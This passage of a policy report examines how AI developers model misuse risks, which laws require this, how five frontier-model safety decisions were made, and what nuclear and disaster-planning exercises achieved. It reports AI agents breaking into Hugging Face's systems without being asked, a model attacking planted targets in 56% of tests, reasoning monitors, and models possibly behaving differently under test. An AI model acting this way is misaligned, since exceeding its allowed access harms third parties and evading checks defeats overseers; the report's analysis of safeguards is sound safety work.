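The high and low totals differ by a factor of 400, which matters more than the choice between "low" and "very low". Anthropic expects such an attack to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, and its February report quotes an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. On that basis, the expected damage would be about $320 billion a year at the high end and $0.8 billion at the low end. The high figure would justify enormous spending on prevention, but many companies spend more than the low figure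 on security.

thezvi thinks even the high estimate is too low. Conditional on a group being able to succeed, thezvi would put the chance of an attempt well above 10%, since Anthropic itself had cited evidence in February that some countries run secret weapons programmes. A second objection is that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. If the 1% to 10% range describes groups without AI, the totals give a baseline risk and still need an estimate of uplift. If it already includes AI, readers need to know which models and which safeguards Anthropic had in mind.

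These criticisms are possible only because Anthropic published the steps. It could make its verbal ratings just as open to criticism by defining them, for instance using "very low" for a yearly chance below one in 10,000 and "low" for a chance between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. This wouldn't make the estimate more accurate, but readers could compare February's ratings with August's and check whether a word has the same meaning in two sections of the same report.

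### Who checked the reports?

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, reviewed the February report's section on the risks from automated research, but not its sections on weapons. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. A public reader would have had much less evidence. METR recommends its original review, which covers the report as METR first received it. The updated review accounts for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

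The August report had no outside review. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic had not requested one, and thezvi recommends that it request one next time. Anthropic instead gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. According to The Next Web, the model took 24 minutes and began by noting that it had a conflict of interest. It criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but said it would have needed more time to address some of them fully.

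This kind of review is inexpensive and can cover more internal material than a person could read. It doesn't replace an independent review, because Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose its instructions and decided what to do about its findings. The reviewing model may also share blind spots with the models it assesses. The same circularity arises when AI systems supply risk estimates.

Outsiders have examined parts of the weapons work, including the chemical and biological assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, and thezvi reports that Britain's AI Security Institute is much better at finding jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. But reviewing a model's abilities or trying to break its filters is unlikely to reveal that the filters are switched off on another route to the model. To find that out, a reviewer would need a list of every route and would have to send the same forbidden request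 through each one. The reviewer should build the list from the company's traffic and access records, since a list from the safety team could have the same omission as the February report.

### The European Union and California

The law requires some of this work, but how much varies by jurisdiction. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that a company can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines if they break it.

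| | EU Code of Practice and AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| In effect | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 |
| Threat scenarios and risk modelling | Required | Method left to the company |
| Estimate of likelihood and harm | Required, but may be in words | Method left to the company |
| Outside assessment | Required for model tests, with exceptions | Company must describe how it uses outsiders |
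| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The EU's rules are closer to what risk modellers recommend. A company that signs the Code has to write scenarios for each serious risk, use up-to-date modelling methods and estimate both probability and severity. But the Code accepts qualitative estimates, so a company could comply by giving a rating such as "moderate". It also lets companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, as long as they explain and justify them. The detailed assessments go to the AI Office, so outside researchers may see only a summary.

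SB 53 puts more weight on publication. When developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, a much lower bar than Anthropic's. Anthropic says in its Risk Report that it uses the word in its ordinary sense and deals with the legal definitions in separate documents. Anthropic (2026) lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy on its transparency page. A risk that is "very low" in the Risk Report may therefore not be very low by California's definition, which covers smaller and more frequent disasters.

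The law fines companies for breaking their own frameworks but doesn't require specific promises, which will tend to encourage vague ones. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise to keep the yearly risk below one in 10,000 than a promise to take "appropriate" measures. SaferAI's researchers add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. They found that companies rely on vague wording, though they did so before anyone could see how courts would treat it.

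New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic has supported another measure, SB 315 in Illinois, according to thezvi.

### Would these laws have caught the missing filters?

California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption probably covers Anthropic's February rating, because nothing suggests the company knew about the gap at the time. Someone could still argue that it was unreasonable to rate the risk without checking whether the filters were on. It would be harder to prove the rating false, because nobody has defined "very low".

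SB 53's duty to report incidents would probably not have applied either. It covers catastrophic harm that has occurred, death or injury caused by a stolen or altered model or by loss of control of a model, and models that deceive their developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk. An eleven-month filter failure with no known harm doesn't seem to fit any of these. Aviation regulators, by contrast, collect reports of near misses because these are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

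The EU Code comes closer, because it requires companies to assess whether their safeguards work and to keep monitoring the risk after release. An official who asked for evidence that the filters ran on every route to the model could have uncovered the gap in 2025. However, the AI Office had no power to impose fines until August 2026.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days in California and will have to do so within 72 hours in New York. Both periods start only when the company learns of the incident, so the deadlines do not help find incidents that the company has missed.

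## Have these exercises changed what AI companies do?

The law leaves most safety decisions to the companies, so threat scenarios and risk models matter mainly if companies act on them. An exercise has changed a decision only if the company would have decided differently without it. The order of events is weak evidence of this, because a company that adds a filter after writing a scenario may have already planned the filter before writing it.

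Some evidence can suggest that a threat scenario changed a company's decision, although nobody can rerun the release without the scenario to check. For example, a company may treat two similar systems differently because only one failed a test chosen in advance, or a safeguard may have features that only the scenario explains. Expensive measures are stronger evidence than cheap ones, which a company might adopt for its reputation. Insiders could also reveal what the company would otherwise have done, but those who talk publicly usually do so on its behalf.

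The table describes five decisions. "High" and "Critical" are levels of dangerous ability in OpenAI's safety framework. A High system needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

| Decision | Stated trigger | Scenario or number involved | What changed | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4 stronger protections (May 2025) | Tests could not rule out serious help with weapons | Weapons scenario, and a limit on uplift in a trial | Filters, rewards for finding jailbreaks, protection against theft | Anthropic had already planned it |
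| OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology (July 2025) | Small gains over models already near the threshold | Weapons scenarios | Monitoring of all use, account bans | Preparations under way, Anthropic's example |
| OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber (February 2026) | Passed three tests | Skills drawn from past attacks, with test scores | Monitoring, vetted access to advanced functions | OpenAI already expected to reach High |
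| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Large increase in abilities | No policy threshold required it | Access only for selected partners | Limited computing capacity, publicity |
| OpenAI names GPT-6 Astra Critical in cyber (September 2026) | Found and exploited unknown flaws | Threshold set in advance, tests, expert trials | Delays, limited access to cyber functions | A security incident that summer |

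The companies explained these decisions with test results and expert opinion. They did not give a yearly probability of an attack or an expected number of deaths.

### Two models released together

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3. On the same day, it released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 with its ordinary protections. The models' test results might explain this difference, which would be hard to attribute to publicity or pressure from competitors.

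Anthropic says it took the limit for its trial of weapons plans from its threat analysis, which found that the risk stayed acceptable if people using a model scored up to 2.8 times as high as people without AI, while a ratio of five or more added significant risk. Sonnet 4 scored low enough to meet the limit, while Opus 4 scored just below it, with a result too imprecise to rule out a higher ratio. Trials with eight to ten people per group are a weak basis for such a fine distinction.

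The models also scored differently on some of the other tests. In two tests of multi-stage virology work, a score below 50% would have cleared a model and a score above 80% would have indicated a dangerous level of ability. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%, and Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64%. However, each model beat the experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the 27 that would have worried Anthropic. The company describes no formula for combining these results, so the final decision was a matter of judgement.

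The limit of 2.8 is the closest any of the five decisions comes to using a number from a risk model. Anthropic says its best estimates of how a trial result translates into real-world uplift rely on a probabilistic model. But it withholds the details of its weapons scenarios to avoid encouraging attempts, so outsiders cannot check how it arrived at 2.8.

The comparison between the two models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic had partly made the decision before it tested them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to apply these protections to its next frontier model even if it had not shown they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready in time and to start learning how to improve them. Opus 4 was that model, so it would probably have received the protections even with a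 lower score. Earlier tests had some influence, since Anthropic made this plan after seeing Sonnet 3.7 improve on weapons-related tasks.

The scenarios had a clearer effect on the design of the protections. Biosecurity specialists had told Anthropic that the danger lay mainly in AI's help with long processes, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks rather than trying to block every commonly available fact. At first, the filters covered only biological weapons. A company that cared only about its reputation would have had more reason to block single alarming answers, because those make the news.

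The protections against theft also follow from a scenario, in which a skilled group without a state's resources steals the model. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model. Large models take a long time to copy at a limited speed, which gives the company time to notice a theft. At 10 megabits per second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take more than nine days to copy. Most of the other controls Anthropic describes are good practice at any company with valuable secrets, and Anthropic might have adopted them without a weapons scenario.

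### A route that the threshold did not cover

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run programs and carry out long tasks. The company treated it as High in biology, which its Preparedness Framework defines as being able to help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. But OpenAI's earlier models were already "on the cusp" of that level, and several small improvements could together bring a model up to it.

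The test results were mixed. SecureBio found that the agent was about as good as the older o3 model at tasks that did not depend on combining many sources. On ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5, but SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours the agent. Seven other experts saw potential for significant uplift, especially for graduate students with laboratory experience. They also thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and that the agent's mistakes could set someone back by months. If the framework had required proof of danger, the agent would probably not have counted as High.

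OpenAI's scenario work also identified a risk outside its threshold. The threshold concerns novices who make and use known biological agents, but experts who helped with the threat modelling warned that the AI agent could also directly help other experts create or modify them. OpenAI says it reduced this risk too before the launch. This is good evidence that the exercise influenced the company, because testing whether the AI agent helps novices would not have revealed this risk. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had named the safeguards it added for this reason, since a filter meant to stop novices might also have stopped many experts.

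The same exercise suggested that an attacker would have to use the agent for weeks or months, so it is worth looking for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations and banning the user, as well as checking each answer. OpenAI did both. It ran all of the agent's traffic through a quick check for biological content, and a second AI model examined anything flagged.

OpenAI staff defended the decision in similar terms. Keren Gu, a safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had activated the safeguards even though it lacked definitive evidence. A colleague said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without them. Both are insiders, but neither said what the company would have done without the threat model. OpenAI had announced stronger biological safeguards in June 2025, the month after Anthropic released Opus 4, so it may have been ready to use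 them on whatever it launched next.

*Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and recommends that other developers do the same. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique of the launch, points out that OpenAI did not say whether it had the protection against theft that its framework requires at this level. It adds that the standard is so vague that a claim to have met it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Outsiders can't test who is able to copy the model, although they can test whether the agent refuses a dangerous request.

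### Three more successes in about a hundred attempts

OpenAI based its cyber tests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on a study of past attacks. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines High cyber capability as the ability to remove bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale. OpenAI studied past incidents that had caused severe harm in this way and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or escape notice. It chose one test for each skill and set a passing score.

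If a severe attack needs all three skills, a model that fails any of the tests cannot cause one. A model that passes all three might still be unable to, because the tests are easier than real attacks. For instance, OpenAI's practice networks had no defenders who might interrupt the attack. OpenAI therefore describes passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High.

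This is a clear case of a scenario leading to a test and the test to a decision, but the decision may have depended on a tiny difference. OpenAI says the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short on consistency, which it measures by how often a model can break into web applications. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded 87% of the time and the new model 90%, and OpenAI calls their performance comparable. It ran 34 exercises three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be due to chance. If this test separated the two models, slightly better luck for GPT-5.2-Codex might have led OpenAI to apply the safeguards one release earlier.

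The rule also assumes that future attacks will need the same skills as past ones. Human attackers need consistency partly because their time is limited. Someone with an AI system might make thousands of clumsy attempts and do serious damage with the few that succeed.

Once OpenAI treated the model as High, it applied what it called its "most comprehensive cybersecurity safety stack to date" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot that gives trusted users more freedom to use the model for defence. OpenAI had already written that a model it released in November 2025 did not reach High, but that models would cross the threshold "in the near future". It could therefore have prepared the safeguards before it had the scores, in which case the scores would mainly have affected when it applied the safeguards.

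OpenAI's public explanation was less careful than its technical one. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that this was the company's first model that "hits" High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was not certain the model had reached that level.

### Is "cannot rule out" a finding or a precaution?

Anthropic used almost the same words about Opus 4 as OpenAI did about GPT-5.3-Codex. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, but that if it could not rule out the risk, "we want to bias towards caution" (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the decision as "precautionary and provisional".

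The decisions were therefore precautions, but they depended on threat modelling. The companies used the scenarios to decide which abilities mattered, and tests showed that a model might have them. The companies then treated the remaining doubt as a reason for protection, without having calculated that the expected harm exceeded the cost of the safeguards.

That calculation might not have changed the decision. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million a year and would prevent $500 million of expected harm if the system is dangerous. They are worth having if the chance that the system is dangerous is above 2%, so the company doesn't need to know whether it is 10% or 60%. But if the safeguards cost $300 million, perhaps because they delay a release, the chance has to be above 60%. "Cannot rule out" could describe a chance of either 10% or 60%, so it is a good enough reason for the $10 million safeguards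 but not for the $300 million ones.

The phrase "cannot rule out" also becomes less informative as tests become too easy. By May 2025, even Sonnet 3.7 scored above the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so Anthropic could no longer use the test to clear any of its leading models. A company with no test hard enough to clear a model may say "cannot rule out" more because it lacks good tests than because the model poses a new danger.

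A provisional precaution can also last a long time. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the protections from Claude Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model didn't need them. In July 2026, it was still applying Level 3 protections to the much newer Claude Opus 5. Keeping them is probably right for a more capable model, but it means Anthropic never had to say what test result would justify removing them.

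### A restriction that no threshold required

Restricting Claude Mythos Preview was a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than adding filters would have been, because most customers could not use the model at all. Anthropic says it decided against general release because of the large increase in the model's abilities, and that it instead used the model with selected partners for cyber defence. It also said that its safety policy did not require the restriction.

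The restriction shows that concern about misuse can change a major decision. It also shows the weakness of the formal exercise. Anthropic's February Risk Report did not include cyber attack by criminals or states among its four priority threats, yet two months later the company kept its best model off the market because of the model's cyber abilities. Staff must have had some idea of how attackers would use it, even if the company had no threshold for cyber abilities.

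Limited access may also have suited Anthropic for other reasons. A very capable model can be expensive to run, and a model that is too dangerous to release attracts attention. Neither is an established motive, and Anthropic still gave up sales. Its internal estimates of demand and computing capacity would show how much it gave up.

Critics also questioned whether Anthropic had followed the part of the policy that did apply. When the company releases a significantly more capable model, it must publish a discussion of how the model affects its latest Risk Report. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that it missed the policy's deadline for doing so. The restriction may still have been the right decision, but a late explanation makes it harder for outsiders to check the reasons for it.

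Companies may hold back a model for reasons other than caution. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported in August that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily within the company and had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to release. It also admitted that it was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

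### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before and was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had more evidence, and it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

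A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. In expert-led assessments, Astra found and combined unknown flaws to take control of a computer through a hardened browser, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. In a test built from recently disclosed flaws, it also used two unknown ones. These results are much stronger evidence than a high score on a set of exercises. But successes against a few products do not prove that a model could attack "many" systems, so OpenAI had to extrapolate and erred on the side of caution.

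OpenAI then limited Astra's functions. Only a small group of testers would have access to advanced cyber work at first, and a programme for defenders would follow. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more often. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, before counting the other safeguards. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it did not estimate the remaining risk or say how much risk would have been acceptable.

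OpenAI's extra monitoring of its model Astra is the change described here that most clearly would not have happened without a threshold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new automated monitoring of the reasoning and actions of OpenAI's models. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, this covers tests that involve tools and all training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Once OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to every other use of Astra with tools. The extension applied only to Astra. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers.

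### Pauses that followed the companies' own agents

The rest of OpenAI's slowdown is harder to attribute because it followed a serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, so it was not misuse, and Astra was not involved.

Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until 28 August. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the incident and Astra's possible Critical level as reasons for slowing down, but on 1 September it linked the two-week pause only to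 the incident. The most plausible reading is that the incident caused the pause, and that the assessment of Astra strengthened the case for keeping the largest run on hold.

The scenarios in this report's earlier sections would not have led to these pauses. They begin with a person who wants to do harm and usually end with safeguards on a released product, whereas this attack had no malicious user and came from the developer's own testing. OpenAI already monitored its coding agents and the training it considered most dangerous, but not every run with tools. Based on later tests, it believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. Like Anthropic with its contractors, OpenAI had a protection but was not using it everywhere it was needed.

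An incident is more persuasive than a scenario because nobody can argue that it is impossible. Before July, OpenAI's managers could have imagined agents escaping from a test, but they would have had to weigh that forecast against the certain losses from stopping work. After the attack, OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". No published record describes a comparable halt in training caused by a misuse scenario alone, although the assessment of Astra did delay parts of that model's development.

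The incident also gave OpenAI a new scenario to test. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems, to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but its reliability depends on the number of tests. If there were 50, zero attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

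OpenAI now has separate plans for malicious users and for models that act without permission. The same monitoring can help with both, but they require different evidence. A company cannot observe how many people want to attack, but it can run its own agents through the same situation thousands of times and count how often they act without permission. This makes the models' behaviour easier to measure, provided the tests resemble the real work and the model does not behave differently when tested.

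### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The strongest evidence against the influence of risk assessment is a change in Anthropic's safety policy. According to GovAI, the company originally committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of danger. It replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors, and it no longer commits the company to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over them.

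Anthropic's reason was that one company's pause achieves little if others continue. Semafor reported an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that flexible responses were better than binding the company in advance. This is the argument from marginal risk again. Total risk may even rise if the careful developer stops and a careless one takes the lead.

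Critics reply that the pledge was valuable because it would have been hard to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes the company as replacing hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself, but appreciates its honesty and thinks withdrawing a commitment openly is better than quietly breaking it later. The pledge may have been unwise for one company to make, but without it, a finding of high risk no longer leads automatically to a pause.

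Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop if it found that a system would add 1% a year to the chance of a catastrophe and that no available safeguard would help. Now the decision also depends on how far ahead its competitors are, which a misuse model doesn't estimate. The exercise still matters because it estimates the risk the company would accept by continuing, but its result alone no longer determines whether the company must stop.

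Anthropic has also changed the policy often, issuing four more versions between 2 April and 8 July 2026. Revisions can correct mistakes quickly, but a commitment is less reliable if the company may rewrite it before the next model arrives.

Anthropic's threshold for more advanced weapons shows how hard it is to judge such revisions. In May 2025, the level above the one applied to Opus 4 concerned AI that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for example by designing a novel weapon, greatly speeding up existing work or removing technical barriers. By 2026, the corresponding threshold, CB-2, concerned novel weapons. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. It might have crossed the older threshold, depending on the kind of help it could give.

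Anthropic had warned in 2025 that its work on this level was preliminary and that it might revise the definition as it learned which threats mattered most. If that is the reason for the change, threat modelling improved the policy as intended. Critics had already complained that Anthropic broke a promise in its first policy by activating the third safety level before defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that a later revision had changed how the levels worked. A threshold that becomes narrower as models approach it could reflect either a better understanding of the threats or a wish to avoid crossing it. Anthropic could make it easier to tell which by assessing each new model against both the old and new definitions for a year after any change.

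Although Anthropic dropped the pledge, it halted general releases nine months later, as Eadicicco reported on 30 November. The halt could be a response to a risk assessment, to the summer's incidents or to both. Under the original policy, outsiders could at least have asked which threshold had caused the pause and which protections would end it.

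## What happened when other fields used such exercises?

AI companies have used threat scenarios for only a few years, so their record can't yet show whether such exercises prevent disasters. The nuclear industry has used a similar method for half a century, and Touzet and colleagues partly attribute its improved safety to risk modelling. Emergency planners, however, have more than once described a coming catastrophe quite accurately and still been unprepared when it happened.

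### A study meant to reassure the public

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began to study how likely a reactor was to melt down. Congress would soon decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry must pay after an accident. Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, writes in *The Reactor Safety Study* that officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. Engineers had lacked the data and methods to prove this until the late 1960s.

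No meltdown of the kind the study was about had ever happened, so Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission used fault trees to calculate how often smaller failures, such as those of pumps and valves, would combine to cause one. The work took three years and cost $3 million. The NRC, which had by then taken over regulation, published the final report, known as WASH-1400, in October 1975. According to the NRC's press release, someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

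Critics attacked the calculations so strongly that in 1977 the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. The NRC's chairman later sent Congress the agency's response (Hendrie, 1979). Lewis's group had praised the method and called fault trees and event trees the best available tool where there was enough data. But it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the stated margins of error were far too narrow.

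One reason was that the study could not properly estimate failures with a shared cause. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. If a flood or a maintenance mistake also disables both pumps one time in 1,000, a double failure is about 11 times as likely. AI risk models that treat the steps of an attack as independent can be wrong for the same reason.

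The reviewers criticised the executive summary most harshly, for playing down both the uncertainty and the possible consequences of an accident. Lewis told the NRC that it was a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and not really a summary of the report.

On 18 January 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. Staff could still use the study's method to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. This was sensible, because an error that affects every estimate equally doesn't change their ranking. Even so, one senior official recalled that the decision had "a chilling effect on the staff".

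### The accident that revived the method

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, equipment failed, the operators at times misunderstood the reactor's condition, and the core gradually lost its cooling water. Rasmussen's team had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown.

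The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says the study "prophetically" identified the weaknesses that led to the accident. That seems a little generous. The team ranked a kind of accident as important but did not predict that one would happen, and a list of several important kinds has a good chance of including the first that does. The finding had also been in print for more than three years before the accident and did not prevent it.

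The commissions that investigated the Three Mile Island accident called for more use of risk assessment. By 1982 the NRC's chairman considered the method important for licensing, new designs and inspection priorities. Wellock argues that this happened because analysts no longer had to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies and could concentrate on making them safer.

### What the plants changed

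In 1988 the NRC asked the owner of every US nuclear plant to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. In 1991 it extended the request to cover earthquakes, fires, high winds and floods. The aims included understanding the most likely severe accidents at each plant and, where necessary, changing equipment and procedures to make them less likely (NRC, 1996).

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not define "vulnerability", so each plant owner used its own definition. *Perspectives on plant vulnerabilities & other plant and containment improvements* (1996) reports that only 20% of plants declared any vulnerabilities in the examinations of failures that begin inside the plant. Most owners still listed improvements, so the declarations are a poor guide to what the exercise achieved.

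The NRC's *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program* (2002) gives more detail about the examinations of earthquakes, fires and other external events. The NRC received 70 submissions covering every operating reactor in the country.

| | Earthquakes | Fires |
|---|---|---|
| Owners that declared a vulnerability | Few | 2 |
| Share that reported improvements | 70% of plants | Over 60% of owners |
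| Equipment or structures | 84% of the plants with improvements | About 40% of some 240 improvements |
| Procedures and training | About 20% of the plants with improvements | About 60% of some 240 improvements |
| Maintenance and housekeeping | About 60% of the plants with improvements | Included in procedures |

This was more than the NRC had once expected. When it planned an earlier programme of 11 plant studies, it assumed that perhaps four plants would make changes.

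Most of the earthquake improvements were cheap. *Quarterly Status for the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Implementation Plan* (Callan, 1997) describes owners anchoring equipment, bolting cabinets together, replacing weak relays and finding safer places to keep ladders and gas cylinders. At Millstone 2 in Connecticut, the owner rerouted control cables away from a possible fire in the turbine building. Engineers found many of the earthquake problems by walking through the plant and looking, and they might never have done this so thoroughly without the exercise.

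The risk estimates were much less dependable than the repairs. Owners' estimates of the yearly chance that a fire would damage the core ranged from about 1 in 25 million to 1 in 5,000, and many owners had little confidence in their own figures. The owner of the Quad Cities plant in Illinois first reported fire vulnerabilities, then did a more detailed analysis and concluded there were none. It made improvements anyway, and took some of them into account in the second analysis.

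One weakness of the counts is that they come from the owners. Some owners proposed earthquake improvements without firmly committing to them. The NRC checked whether the submissions were reasonable but did not verify the results, and it visited and reviewed in more detail only four plants. In October 1997, its staff still planned to check whether owners had done what they promised.

### Operating data, a regulator and repetition

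Nobody can test a reactor's overall risk estimate directly. If each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a core melt per year, a fleet of 100 should have one about every century. But parts fail much more often. If engineers test the fleet's 200 emergency generators every month and 1% of the tests fail, they see about 24 failures a year, enough to correct a bad estimate quickly. Callan's plan included collecting such data on equipment and human performance, and examining incidents that could have led to core damage but didn't.

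The NRC could also require plant owners to answer its questions and send inspectors to check. It wanted at least one inspector based at every site to complete a new course on risk assessment by the end of 1998. Inspectors also needed current studies, but many of the original examinations were out of date by 1997. Although the NRC did not require owners to update them, many did and used the results to decide which work to do first. The agency has never relied on probabilities alone and still combines them with engineering judgement.

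A regulator with these powers may still fail to act. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, objected that some "high priority" nuclear safety issues had remained open for nearly 20 years. The group blamed a bias towards industry. Finding and ranking a plant's safety problems seems to be much easier than getting the expensive ones fixed.

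The nuclear case is also of little use for understanding attackers. The NRC left sabotage and terrorism out of the plant examinations for earthquakes, fires and floods. Unlike a failing generator, an attacker looks for the weakest safeguard. The American bioterrorism assessment of 2006, which had to account for such attackers, was much less successful.

### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004, about 250 emergency officials met in Baton Rouge to plan for a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for the exercise. In the scenario, a slow Category 3 hurricane pushed water over the levees, flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later but killed far fewer people, mainly because most residents left in time. The scenario had assumed that only about a third would leave.

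The participants drafted plans for rescue, medical care, shelter and debris. They estimated that the state would need about 1,000 shelters and identified 784. The overall plan was still a draft when Katrina hit. Responders used parts of it for rescue and medical care, but the planners had done much less about transport for people without cars. The US Senate committee reported in *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006) that Louisiana's transport department, which was responsible for arranging buses, had done nothing to prepare.

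Louisiana did considerably improve its plan for using both sides of the motorways to evacuate drivers. The state rewrote the plan after Hurricane Ivan caused huge traffic jams in September 2004, and the new version worked well when people evacuated before Katrina. Officials had learned from a recent failure that they and hundreds of thousands of voters had experienced.

### Exercise Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

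Exercise Cygnus tested Britain's response to an influenza pandemic over three days in October 2016, with about 950 participants. Its organisers concluded that the country's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Their recommendations included a single description of how the national response would work, emergency laws prepared in advance, and extra capacity for social care and for handling the dead.

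The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, whose first report came out in 2024, heard that the government had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations by the time of the pandemic. Officials had moved staff to planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union. The exercise still had some use, because officials had drafted emergency legislation that became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. But completing all 22 recommendations would not have been enough. The scenario began several weeks into an influenza outbreak and concentrated on coping with a virus that had already spread, so participants had little reason to ask how to stop one.

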